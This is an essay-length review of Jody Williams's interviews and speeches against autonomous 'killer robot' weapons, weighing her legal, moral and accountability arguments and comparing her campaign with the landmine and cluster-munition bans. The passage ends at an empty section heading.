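# Jody Williams's talks and interviews against killer robots

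## Jody Williams, her two campaigns and the recordings

Jody Williams (born 1950) is an American peace activist who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the coalition she had built to outlaw anti-personnel mines by treaty. Since 2012 she has argued for a similar treaty against "killer robots", weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision. She is a co-founder and spokeswoman of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots. She has written a few articles on the subject but has made her case mostly by talking to broadcasters, diplomats, reporters and lecture audiences.

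Her first public protest, in May 1970, was against the Vietnam War. She was a 19-year-old student, and she told Adam Smith in the Nobel Prize podcast *Jody Williams* (2014) that the war destroyed her belief that the United States only ever acted for the good of others. She then spent eleven years working against US military intervention in Central America, chiefly in El Salvador. Burned out, she was looking for an ordinary job when Bobby Mueller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Thomas Gebauer of the German relief organisation medico international asked her to bring non-governmental organisations together against landmines. The campaign began in October 1992 with two member organisations and, as she put it on the history podcast America: History's *I Am... Jody Williams*, "a staff of one, me". Within five years governments had agreed the Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits the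 use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. In 2006 she and five other women laureates founded the Nobel Women's Initiative, which uses the prestige of the prize to support women's groups working for peace, and she joined the campaign against killer robots as its representative.

### Terms

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch (2024), the monitoring organisation that has done much of the Campaign's staff work, defines it similarly. Campaigners call a fully autonomous weapon a "killer robot". The name suggests science fiction, so the roboticist Noel Sharkey specified at the Campaign's launch that he meant computer-directed weapons, not self-willed machines like those in *The Terminator*. Soldiers and lawyers say there is a "human in the loop" when a person has to decide on each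 attack before the weapon fires.

The laws of war, or international humanitarian law, limit how anyone may fight. The rule of distinction requires fighters to tell civilians from combatants and aim only at combatants. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who sees a truck parked beside a clinic has to decide whether it is military, and then whether destroying it is worth the danger to the patients. Much of the legal argument about autonomous weapons is about whether a machine could make either judgement.

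The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a United Nations treaty whose members meet in Geneva to restrict or prohibit particular weapons. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers before the weapon had come into general use, and the Campaign wants a similar pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. States have discussed the subject at the CCW since 2014. Morley (2015), in *Debate on Autonomous Weapons Resumes*, reported that an experts' meeting attended by 88 states in April 2015 showed wide agreement that such weapons needed controlling, but no agreement on how to do it. That is a serious obstacle because the CCW works by consensus, so any member state can block a decision. The talks have continued since most of Williams's recordings were made, and Travers (2026), in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, listed a further session for 16 to 20 November 2026.

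### How the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began

Williams gave her fullest account of how the campaign began to Smith in 2014. Some years earlier, she had been writing an article about the US military, the CIA and the use of drones for killings that she considered illegal. Her research convinced her that drones would soon look like the Model T Ford, an early model on the way to weapons that could pick targets and kill them unaided. Horrified, she talked about it in her kitchen with her husband, Steve Goose, who ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. They had met through the landmine campaign, and Goose had later helped lead the coalition behind the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. She told him that these weapons scared her more than nuclear ones, which surprised her, since she had grown up practising for nuclear attack under a school desk. She persuaded him to join her in calling together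 organisations they knew from earlier campaigns and forming a steering committee.

The article was probably one she published in April 2011 in the *International Journal of Intelligence Ethics*, in which she called for a ban on "fully autonomous attack and kill robotic weapons". The Campaign's launch announcement, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013), lists it among her credentials. If it is the same piece, it was published a year and a half before the Campaign's founding meeting.

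Others had started before Williams, but they play only a small part in her account. Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020) dates the founding of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control to 2009. Its co-founders included the philosopher of technology Asaro, Sharkey and the physicist Jürgen Altmann, and it gave the later Campaign its technical expertise. The Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi published a report on drones and robots in warfare in May 2011. In March 2012 the British group Article 36 called for a ban on military systems that select and attack targets autonomously.

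Representatives of seven organisations set up the Campaign at a meeting in New York on 19 October 2012. Its coordinator was Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who had worked on both the landmine and cluster munition treaties. She still held the post three years later, according to speakers' biographies that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gave to the press. The Campaign's founding text was *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published on 19 November 2012. In it, the lawyer Bonnie Docherty set out how such weapons could violate the laws of war. Mines Action Canada called it the first in-depth report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. The Campaign launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, a day after 60 people from 33 organisations had met there to plan strategy.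 By then its steering committee had nine members, including the Nobel Women's Initiative.

Williams acknowledged to Smith that some organisations had already been making statements on their own, "but nobody was bringing people together to work on it". The dates fit that claim, since the scientists' committee was three years old before there was any coalition for it to join. They fit less well with the shorter version she gave to America: A History more than a decade later, in which she and her husband "conceived of and started" the campaign in their kitchen. The couple brought experience of running a coalition and a list of people who had already won two treaties. Others supplied the technical case and most of the legal work. This roughly matches her own view of social movements, as in the 2014 podcast she complains at some length about the myth that one person changes the world.

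The coalition grew from 54 member organisations in 25 countries, according to an undated profile of Williams by the Nobel Women's Initiative, to more than 60, according to a statement to the CCW by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), and then to 130 groups in 60 countries, according to Military Times (2019).

### The recordings and their dates

Williams has been speaking publicly about killer robots for well over a decade, and she repeats many of the same sentences from one recording to the next. Her view of the situation has changed over time, though, so the dates matter. In Democracy Now!'s *Killer Robots*, an American news broadcast of 20 November 2012, Goose said most roboticists thought the weapons were ten to thirty years away, though some expected crude versions sooner. In April 2016, Williams told the Indian news site Firstpost in Geneva that the weapons were "essentially real"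 and that roboticists had thought the Campaign's earlier estimate of a couple of decades was crazy (Mitra, 2016, *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*).

Her opinion of the diplomats changed faster. In October 2015, she still praised the "remarkably fast" start of talks in *Statement by Jody Williams, Nobel Peace Prize Laureate* (2015). Six months later, at the end of a week of talks, she told Mitra that some governments meant to "go slow and aim low". She can also overstate how little the subject is discussed. In September 2019, on her way to Vatican meetings about killer robots and artificial intelligence, she told Inter Press Service that "nobody is talking about them" (*We Have Swung into the Dark Ages*, 2019). Yet *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019), by her own coalition, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, counted at least 41 states that raised the matter at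 that autumn's UN General Assembly. Her remark is fairer as a comment on the general public.

Several of the recordings are undated, including the speech on HagueTalks' page *Jody Williams*. The page links the speech to an event in The Hague on women as "agents of Peace and Security". It describes the Campaign as recent and her 2013 memoir as new, which suggests a date between 2013 and 2015. Williams was in the city in April 2015, since Democracy Now!'s *Nobel Peace Prize Laureate Launches Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* comes from a gathering there of about a thousand women, marking the centenary of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. The speech may well be from the same visit, but that is a guess.

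The date and venue of her TEDx talk, "Killer Robots & Human Security", are easier to establish. The Better India's *TEDx Gateway* (2019) announced her as a speaker at the TEDxGatewaySalon in Mumbai on 29 March 2019. The notice was written in partnership with the organisers before the event, so it confirms the planned date but not that the evening went to plan. Sibert (2021), in *Learning From Jody Williams*, reproduces the video's caption, which presents killer robots as the third revolution in warfare. Williams also used that phrase in the title of an article for the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*. She also spoke in Berlin in March 2019.

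Common Dreams (2021) dates the interview with the Faces of Peace initiative to March 2021, and Inter Press Service carries excerpts from the text. The episode of America: A History must date from the last months of 2025, because Williams mentions that the primatologist Jane Goodall has just died.

The Nobel podcast exists in two versions. The original runs 49 minutes and was released on 13 March 2014, according to the Nobel organisation's interview page, also titled *Jody Williams* (2014). The organisation later reissued the conversation with a new introduction. The interview page also has short clips, filmed in Stockholm in September 2013, on subjects such as the business of war and Williams's childhood influences.

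The last two events on the list took place in the United States. On 18 April 2013, five days before the London launch and a month after her memoir came out, she appeared with Pat Mitchell in Paley Center for Media's *She's Making Media* (2013), held in New York at the media museum Mitchell headed. On 21 October 2019 she sat beside Wareham and the technology executive Liz O'Sullivan at the Campaign's first press conference at UN headquarters, which the Austrian mission co-sponsored. UNifeed's *UN / KILLER ROBOTS* (2019), the UN's video record, contains only two short extracts from Williams. Military Times also quotes her as saying that the weapons "are crossing a moral and ethical Rubicon". She addressed more than a hundred delegates at a side event the same day.

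| Date | Occasion | Audience | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2012 | Democracy Now!, with Steve Goose | US news audience | Her early definition, by contrast with drones, and the plan for a steering committee |
| 18 April 2013 | Paley Center for Media, New York | Museum audience | Her path from landmines to killer robots, on the eve of the launch |
| 13 March 2014 | Nobel Prize podcast with Smith | General listeners | The story of the Campaign's origin |
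| 27 April 2015 | Democracy Now!, The Hague | Peace activists and the programme's audience | The question of who answers for a machine's killing; swarms |
| Undated, about 2013 to 2015 | HagueTalks | Lecture audience | Her reply to people who call the weapons inevitable |
| April 2016 | Interview with Mitra, Geneva | Readers in India | A working definition, and her attack on the consensus rule |
| 29 March 2019 | TEDxGatewaySalon, Mumbai | Lecture audience | Killer robots as a threat to human security |
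| 21 October 2019 | UN press conference, New York | UN correspondents | The arming of surveillance drones as a warning |
| March 2021 | Faces of Peace | Readers | People's needs against the arms industry's |
| Late 2025 | America: A History | History listeners | "Toxic masculinity" as the reason such campaigns are necessary |

The transcripts contain errors, so quotations are best checked against the audio where it exists. Democracy Now! marks both of its texts as rush transcripts. Speech-recognition software produced the Nobel transcript, and the people who corrected it missed many mistakes. Cluster munitions appear as "sequester, munitions" and the Mine Ban Treaty as the "mind being treaty". In the transcript of the 2015 broadcast, Williams seems to weigh civilian deaths against a "so-called military game", but she almost certainly said "gain", a concept central to proportionality. The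 machine transcript of America: A History is the roughest. It gets the first name of its host, Liam Heffernan, wrong and omits years mentioned in the recording, including the one in which Williams says that she and Goose began the Campaign.

Some errors come from Williams's own memory rather than the transcripts. In 2014 she said that governments had agreed within seven months of the launch to hold talks, which would open that May. A year later she told Democracy Now! that the Campaign had brought governments to the table in Geneva within nine months, but it took thirteen. In the 2025 podcast she blames the failure of the UN landmine talks on the Security Council veto. Those talks took place in the CCW, where any member could block a decision, as she had correctly explained to Mitra in 2016. The earlier interviews are more reliable for dates and procedure.

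Web and news searches found no talk or interview by Williams on killer robots from 2026, so the 2025 podcast is the latest known recording. The searches could easily have missed a small local event.

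## What she calls a killer robot, and why she says machines must not decide to kill

Williams usually begins with drones, because that is what people picture when she mentions killer robots. A drone can fly thousands of miles by itself, but somebody at a base watches a screen, chooses a target and presses the button that fires the missile. She told Mitra in 2016 that removing that person would make it a fully autonomous weapon. She called this a working definition and admitted it had complexities, but thought it was enough to start negotiating with. She said states settle the exact definition of a weapon at the end of treaty talks, so she regarded three years of complaints about complexity as a ploy.

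The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons much as Human Rights Watch does. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that sensors pick up heat, movement, shape or sound, and the weapon strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. A weapon that only navigates by itself, or locks on to a target somebody has already chosen, does not count. The ICRC's definition is wider than Williams's. It does not require artificial intelligence, so it includes landmines, and it covers attacks on objects as well as people. Williams mostly means weapons that "target and kill human beings", as she put it in Speakers Corner's *Is Peace an Unattainable Dream?* (2020), an interview for a speakers' agency.

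### Missile defences, sentry guns and swarms

Some warships carry guns that shoot down incoming missiles too quickly for a person to approve each shot. These are autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. Williams accepted in 2016 that no human could respond in time to a sudden barrage, and said that some governments denied having autonomous weapons because they feared a treaty would cover such defences. When Mitra asked whether defensive use would be legitimate, she answered "It would depend" and added that weapons developed for defence are too often used in attacks.

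That answer leaves her without a rule, but Stuart Russell (2022) offers one in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. Russell, an artificial intelligence researcher who campaigns for a ban, says that missile defences are autonomous but not lethal because they aim at missiles, not people. The ICRC similarly wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that attack people or whose effects users cannot predict, and to restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as radars and warships. This division fits Williams's phrase about killing human beings, but it would still let a machine pick out a tank and kill the crew inside.

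South Korea's border sentry guns are harder to classify. Williams said that the flick of a switch could make them autonomous, so whether one is a killer robot depends on its setting. On Democracy Now! in 2012, Goose described a Samsung sentry system as not yet fully autonomous because a person could override it, though he doubted that anyone would. By Williams's own test, an override is not enough, because the gun fires unless somebody stops it, whereas a drone fires only when somebody presses the button.

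On Democracy Now! in 2015, Amy Goodman asked Williams who would control a swarm of robot planes. Williams said the commander who released it would, but "not once it's flying". A defender of the swarm could argue that the launch order is the human decision, and the law gives that argument some support. The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch and carry out the attack, and it holds that the attack begins at activation. But it also says that the user does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. Russell compares this to a chess program, which a person starts but which soon reaches positions nobody has ever seen and chooses its own moves.

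Operators also differ in how much they decide before launch. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) describes a test near Bakhmut in which ten Ukrainian quadcopters flew out with orders to destroy everything they met, so the operators chose no specific target. Russian drones that killed three civilians in July 2026 appear to work differently, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. The operator picks a place, such as a petrol station, and the drone then picks an object there to hit, such as a propane tank. Both are killer robots if the term covers any weapon that attacks without a person looking at a screen and deciding to fire, although the Russian drones seem to have been targeting gas tanks rather than people.

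A launch order is therefore a decision to attack within certain limits. If the limits are so tight that only one ship could trigger the weapon, the commander has in effect chosen the target, but with loose limits the commander has chosen only a time and an area. A treaty would need to account for these degrees of control, which Williams's definition does not do.

### Whether a machine can obey the laws of war

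Williams argues that nobody could use autonomous weapons lawfully, because the laws of war require judgements of distinction and proportionality that machines cannot make when circumstances change unexpectedly. She told Mitra that such weapons "cannot possibly comply". She is more cautious in her article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, the fullest written version of her case, where she writes that machines would have difficulty with changing circumstances and that violations could result.

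In 2012 she relied on Sharkey for the second premise. In a clip on Democracy Now!, he said nothing in artificial intelligence or robotics could tell a combatant from a civilian, or a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. The programme also played a clip of Tom Standage, digital editor of *The Economist*, who argued the opposite. He said engineers could program robot soldiers not to commit war crimes, rape or burn down villages, and that such soldiers would feel no anger or excitement in combat. For these reasons, he said, we might want to trust them with these decisions more than we trust people.

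The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave a fuller version of Standage's argument in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He compares robots with real soldiers, whose record he calls dismal, rather than ideal ones. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target, even if it is destroyed as a result. It may have better sensors than a person and can combine more information before firing. It also need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe, which Arkin says helped cause the USS Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He concludes that if robots eventually broke the law less often than soldiers, they would save civilian lives, and there might even be a moral duty to use them.

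Arkin attaches many conditions. He thought the goal attainable "but not soon and not easily", and his laboratory had tested its prototype only in simulation. Arkin (2015) would limit the weapons to narrow missions, such as clearing rooms or guarding the Korean border, alongside soldiers and with a human override. He supported a moratorium until research showed whether the benefits were real. He and Williams therefore both wanted these weapons kept off the battlefield at the time, but they disagreed about whether good test results should ever allow their use.

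Williams has one good reply to Standage. In the Georgetown article, she points out that people with biases would write the programs, not a neutral "superior intellect." Facial recognition, which some of these weapons would probably use, already has problems with bias. She is less convincing on the claim that technology will improve, which she lists among her opponents' "diversionary arguments" but doesn't answer.

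The technology has improved quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War wrote that drones with machine vision could lock on to a moving target but could not distinguish targets independently. By August 2026, according to Meduza, Ukrainian experts had examined a Russian drone's code and said it showed the kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise and attack. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that small attack drones with autonomous navigation hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, up from 10 to 20 per cent, and can recognise targets from up to two kilometres away. These hit rates do not measure whether the targets were lawful.

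Other results are poorer. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of publicly available detection model on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. The best came close to 30 per cent in average precision, a score that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. All struggled with small objects seen from the air. None had trained on military images, and the researchers concluded that such training was still crucial, so an army with its own data could presumably do better. But the test had only two categories, "person" and "vehicle", the second of which included both family cars and battle tanks, and it did not measure whether the models could separate civilians from combatants.

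Better recognition would let a machine distinguish an ice cream from a rifle, as in Sharkey's example, but it would not resolve the ICRC's examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy is a lawful target during the theft, and the two may look identical. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk. A wounded man may wave incoherently from pain. If a swarm could not recognise surrender or injury and left no survivors, its use might also break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that nobody will be spared.

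As Arkin points out, soldiers get these judgements wrong too. Armies also quantify some of them. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military targeting, uses a "non-combatant casualty value" from US practice that sets a threshold for acceptable civilian harm. But a machine applying that threshold must still identify who is a civilian. The legal argument is therefore strong against autonomous weapons that target people, but it does not establish that every autonomous weapon is unlawful. It is much weaker against those that target submarines, whose status rarely changes between launch and impact.

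### Mercy

When Goodman put Standage's point to her, Williams also argued from compassion. Soldiers often consider other circumstances before deciding whether to kill. Robots cannot feel compassion or empathy, so they are very unlikely to do the same, and some people whom a soldier would have spared will die. Human Rights Watch made a similar argument when it wrote to ask for Russell's support in February 2013.

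Emotions also cause atrocities. Arkin lists revenge after heavy losses, frustration, and pleasure in the power of killing among the reasons for war crimes, and a robot has none of these motives. He also thinks designers can build restraint into a robot without giving it feelings, by making it "first do no harm" when a person's intentions are unclear.

That would reproduce caution, which is only part of mercy. A soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy fighter who is weeping over a friend's body, and may decide not to. Designers could program an exception for such cases, but only if they thought of it beforehand and commanders wanted it. Williams has therefore identified something armies would lose, but she has not shown that they would lose more than they gained, because neither she nor Arkin can say how often soldiers show mercy compared with how often they commit crimes.

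### If the machine never hit the wrong person

Russell now thinks the early emphasis on accidental targeting was a "strategic mistake", because it distracted people from how these weapons would change war. The emphasis also tied the case for a ban to faults that engineers were trying to fix. Williams's other arguments depend much less on those faults.

Her central argument is moral, and she usually makes it by asking how anyone can think it right to let machines make life-and-death decisions. The Georgetown article starts from the premises that people have a right to life and a dignity that others must respect, that ethical decisions in war require empathy and compassion, and that machines are not moral beings. On this argument, a machine that kills someone violates that person's rights, however accurate its aim.

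Williams asserts this more than she argues for it, and others have filled in the reasoning. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit humanitarian worker writing on the ICRC's blog, says that a human may authorise the weapon, but nobody at the moment of killing "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, concedes that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics have admitted. He still considers such targeting wrong, for reasons that come from the foundations of the rule of distinction rather than from its consequences. In August 2026, the heads of the UN and the Red Cross similarly warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" (Al-Monitor, 2026).

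Arkin's objection is strongest against this argument. If a machine would spare civilians whom a frightened soldier would have shot, those civilians die if the machine is banned, and they might not care whether a conscience was involved. Gunners who shell a map reference don't consider each death individually either. A defender of Williams can say that the gunners at least judged that place at that moment, but then they differ from the machine only in degree. The moral argument still applies if the machines are perfectly accurate, but it persuades only people who already believe that a person about to die is owed a human decision, even if some other people die as a result.

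### Who would answer for a killing

In The Hague in 2015, Williams asked her audience to imagine a drone that decides by itself that the room they are sitting in is a target. "Who is accountable?" she asked. Is it the programmer, or Lockheed Martin, which built the drone? The Georgetown article lists the commander who launched it as another possibility. Nobody can put the drone itself on trial. Justice for the victims requires a culprit, but none of the people listed chose the victims, so she fears the crime would go unpunished.

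Lawyers who defend the weapons say the commander remains responsible, as with any other weapon. Arkin agrees that a human must always bear responsibility and would extend that responsibility to scientists, industrialists and policymakers. Russell reports a more exact version of the lawyers' argument, that whoever launches an unlawful attack has acted with either criminal intent or criminal negligence, with no gap between the two.

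There may be a gap in accountability when a commander takes reasonable care and the weapon then does something nobody foresaw. The ICRC would close that gap before launch. In its view, commanders must assess every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and time it is active, and may not use a weapon they don't understand well enough to do this. This is a good answer in principle, but prosecutors would still have to prove what an officer should have known about software that its own makers may not be able to explain.

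The argument is also hard to reconcile with her definition. If the launch order makes the commander answerable for every death, the order begins to look like the human decision she says is missing. She could reply that people sometimes answer for deaths they did not choose, but then somebody is still accountable. Her more cautious wording in the Georgetown article, that it is "unclear" who would be responsible, is easier to defend.

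### War without coffins

Governments hesitate to fight when their own soldiers may die, and Williams argued in 2012 that robots would make war easier to start by removing that risk. She was speaking of the United States, which she thought already went to war "so easily". In the Georgetown article she extends the argument to drone crews. Many crew members find the work so disturbing that they leave, and some speak publicly about it, which autonomous drones would not do. One former pilot called an operation he had joined "cowardly murder", and another learned after leaving that he had taken part in strikes that killed 1,626 people.

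Much of this applies to any weapon that keeps soldiers out of danger, including cruise missiles and ordinary drones, and armies have good reason to protect their troops. Goose accepted in 2012 that robots would reduce military casualties, but said they would shift the burden of war onto civilians. Owuamanam similarly argues that only the side with the machines stops feeling the losses of war.

The points about drone crews and scale are specific to autonomous weapons. Piloted drones need operators, which limits the size of an attack. Russell imagines a shipping container holding a million tiny armed quadcopters that could all attack at once because none of them needs a supervisor. The claim that removing this limit would lead to more wars is a prediction, and Williams offers no evidence for it from the years in which drones have already spared pilots the risk.

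### Swarms that meet, and weapons that turn on crowds

Williams argues that if two armies fight with swarms of autonomous jets and keep their programming secret, neither commander can predict what will happen, because the battle depends on both sets of programs. The fighting could run out of control, perhaps as far as nuclear war. The Georgetown article quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan's 2019 warning of a fight "playing out in microseconds". Williams adds that anything people can build, others can hack.

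Battles between humans are also hard to predict, and opposing armies have always kept their plans secret, but killer robots add speed that leaves no time for a frightened government to call a halt. The ICRC also warns that users may be able to predict a complex swarm's behaviour only as probabilities, and that enemy systems may interact with the swarm unexpectedly. It concludes that swarms based on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so already illegal. Williams's point is therefore stronger than she makes it, and it would hold even if the weapons aimed accurately.

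The risk of hacking is a weaker argument for banning autonomy specifically, because remotely piloted drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The Russian drones Meduza describes had no antennas. Enemies could still tamper with such drones' software before launch or deceive their sensors in flight.

Her last argument is that weapons built for war would end up being used against crowds, because police forces tend to acquire military equipment and authoritarian governments would want machines that suppress protest. She told Democracy Now! in 2015 that she had seen a picture of a spider-like flying drone equipped with tear gas. In *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, an essay she wrote for Vice that October, she cited North Dakota, which had just allowed its police to arm drones with tasers, tear gas and rubber bullets.

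Neither example shows a machine choosing whom to attack, and a state could forbid such machines at home without a treaty. But the danger she describes is plausible. The ICRC (2026), in an August working paper, says that autonomous weapons made to attack people risk spreading to law enforcement, where human rights law permits force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. That standard is stricter than the one for soldiers. A treaty that bans the weapons only in war might not prevent police from using them, however. Russell notes that the ban on chemical weapons forbids irritant chemicals in war, but many countries let their own police use them.

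## The comparison with the landmine treaty

In the 2014 podcast *Jody Williams*, Smith called it a massive success that landmines had become a pariah weapon, since armies must often be tempted to use them. Williams replied, "We want to do the same thing with killer robots." She argues that private organisations and a few willing governments banned landmines in five years without the consent of the great powers, so the same method should work on a new weapon. She told Smith that "the model we created in many ways is more important than the treaty".

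### How the campaign won the ban

At first Williams did not see why anyone would choose to work on landmines. She told America: A History that she sat in Bobby Mueller's office wondering why he and Thomas Gebauer weren't working on nuclear weapons, which could kill everybody. Mueller, who had been paralysed by a bullet in Vietnam, talked about what happens to someone who steps on a mine. She thought of a poor farmer in Vietnam or Mozambique losing a leg, and the idea began to make sense.

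Williams started with two organisations and herself as the only employee, and worked out who else had a reason to join. Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights had written the first reports on what mines did to civilians, and Handicap International was fitting amputees with artificial limbs. She wanted members from countries that made mines and from countries where people stepped on them. Recruiting was easier because nobody had yet run a political campaign against mines, so no organisation had an existing role to protect. The coalition eventually had more than a thousand members.

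Williams says there was "a place for everybody" in the landmine campaign. The steering committee planned about six months ahead, and members chose whether and how to take part. Cambodian campaigners, including Buddhist monks, decided to collect signatures. Campaigners in other countries copied them, and landmine survivors eventually presented a million signatures to the president of a UN meeting in Geneva. Campaigners also laid a simulated minefield at the door of the negotiating room, so the diplomats had to walk through it, and put up a clock that counted new victims during the talks. Williams told Democracy Now! that she wanted to move the negotiations to the biggest minefield in Cambodia and keep the safe path secret until the men at the table agreed to a ban.

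Governments were slower to join. When Williams first visited their UN missions in New York, every official told her, in effect, "go away, girl". Some governments later looked at the evidence and passed national laws against mines. The campaigners worked closely with those governments and got them talking to one another, and these governments became the core group that pushed for a treaty. Williams says she and her colleagues discovered this method as they went along. She also says protest achieves nothing unless governments write the treaty.

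Landmine campaigners first sought a ban through the CCW, whose review of the rules on mines ended in 1996 with restrictions that distinguished "smart" mines from "dumb" ones. Williams told Mitra that the convention came out weaker than before. The obstacle was the CCW's consensus rule, not the Security Council veto that she blamed in the 2025 podcast.

In 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other governments to negotiate a landmine ban within a year and come back to Ottawa to sign it. Williams recalls that Canada was ready to sign even if only two other countries did. The talks moved between capitals. Only governments that endorsed a ban had full voting rights, and a two-thirds majority could settle a disagreement. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, and 122 states signed it that December.

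As the negotiations ended, the campaigners handed out their plan for the next year, which explained what the treaty required each government to do. Williams thinks the diplomats had expected them to declare victory and go home. Mary Wareham told the writers' group Collective 20 that she afterwards helped set up a monitoring project to report on every member's compliance.

### Where the comparison is weak

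Smith pointed out in 2014 that landmines were "a little bit the weapon of the past" and killer robots were weapons of the future. Williams agreed, saying that the old weapons "weren't worth much money" while the new ones meant billions of dollars for researchers and defence companies. This is a large concession, because it means opponents of a ban have far more to lose this time.

She added that industry, rather than military need, was driving much of the robotics work. If so, generals might give up killer robots as readily as many gave up mines. But autonomous weapons need fewer operators, can work without a radio link and can react faster than a person. The landmine campaigners had studies suggesting that mines rarely affected who won a war. An army would be hard to persuade that the same is true of drones whose hit rate rises severalfold when they steer themselves.

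Killer robots also had no victims when the campaign against them began. Doctors had counted landmine injuries in field hospitals, photographers had shown the missing limbs, and survivors could confront diplomats themselves. An autonomous weapon causes no distinctive injury, since a bomb does the same damage however its target was chosen. Even now that such weapons have reached the battlefield, the survivor of a drone attack may never learn whether a pilot or a program chose the target.

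Defining the weapon is another difficulty, though a less serious one than it looks. An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near it. Engineers can add autonomy to many kinds of weapon, and two outwardly identical drones may differ only in their software. But the Mine Ban Treaty also prohibits a way of setting off a weapon, since it forbids a buried charge that its victim detonates but allows one that a soldier detonates by command. A new treaty could similarly prohibit weapons that fire when their sensors detect a person. This argument would help Williams, because it presents the landmine as a primitive relative of the killer robot. Inspection would still be a problem. A government can destroy its mines in front of witnesses, but nobody can tell from the outside what a drone's software permits.

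*How (not) to stop the killer robots*, a 2020 paper by the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer in *Contemporary Security Policy*, makes the most detailed comparison. Its criticism came from a sympathiser, as Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. Rosert and Sauer used earlier research on disarmament to list what helps a campaign succeed: how it describes the weapon, how it wins allies and puts pressure on governments, and where the negotiations take place. They then compared the efforts against landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons on each point.

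Rosert and Sauer found that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots did well at raising awareness, supplying expertise and building a coalition, but that its message and choice of forum were weaker. The name "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the problem sound distant, and better technology could undermine the charge that machines cannot recognise civilians. Only 30 CCW members then supported a ban, and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on mines. Rosert and Sauer recommended putting human dignity ahead of the legal argument and asking for a rule requiring human control instead of a ban on a category of weapon. They also wanted the CCW to start deciding by majority vote, which they believed its treaty allowed.

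Rosert and Sauer's advice on dignity applies more to the coalition than to Williams, who has always argued on moral grounds. They acknowledged that the Campaign had already begun, in a 2019 paper, to ask for a rule on human control. Majority voting would achieve less than they suggest, because the CCW could adopt a protocol that way but could not make the outvoted states join it. Both earlier efforts they examined ended in a ban, so the comparison shows how killer robots differ from two successes but not which differences cause a campaign to fail.

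World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* takes nearly the opposite view on the choice of forum. The campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions each left the CCW after one failed review conference, while the campaign against killer robots stayed for two conference cycles over ten years. The article attributes part of the delay to the COVID-19 pandemic but describes it as surprising that the killer robots campaign had not moved earlier.

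### Blinding lasers and cluster munitions

The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the best evidence that governments can ban a weapon before armies use it widely. Sweden and Switzerland took up the issue in 1986. From 1989 to 1991 the ICRC brought experts together four times to study how such lasers worked, what blindness would do to soldiers' bodies and minds, and whether the law allowed it. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted a policy of not using such weapons and helped persuade other governments. According to Wareham, China has cited the protocol as an example of the kind of treaty it could support on killer robots.

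But governments gave up very little. Everybody could imagine going blind, and armies saw little military use in blinding people. The protocol covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs. Governments also took a different route from the one Williams recommends, agreeing inside the CCW, by consensus and with American help, after experts quietly persuaded them and with much less public campaigning.

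The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can act early when the great powers don't much want a weapon. The landmine treaty shows that a popular campaign can go around the great powers after a weapon has maimed many people. Neither precedent covers what Williams needs, which is to get early action and go around the great powers on a weapon they want badly.

The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, is closer to her method. Only 25 states backed a declaration in favour of a ban at the end of the CCW's 2006 review conference. Norway invited governments to negotiate anyway, despite fears that too few would come, and they agreed on a treaty within two years. Rosert and Sauer counted 30 supporters of a ban on killer robots, which looks less discouraging beside those 25, although they point out that the 25 included several European middle powers.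 Unlike killer robots, cluster munitions also resembled landmines, because the bombs that failed to explode lay on the ground and injured civilians later.

### "Dictatorship by one"

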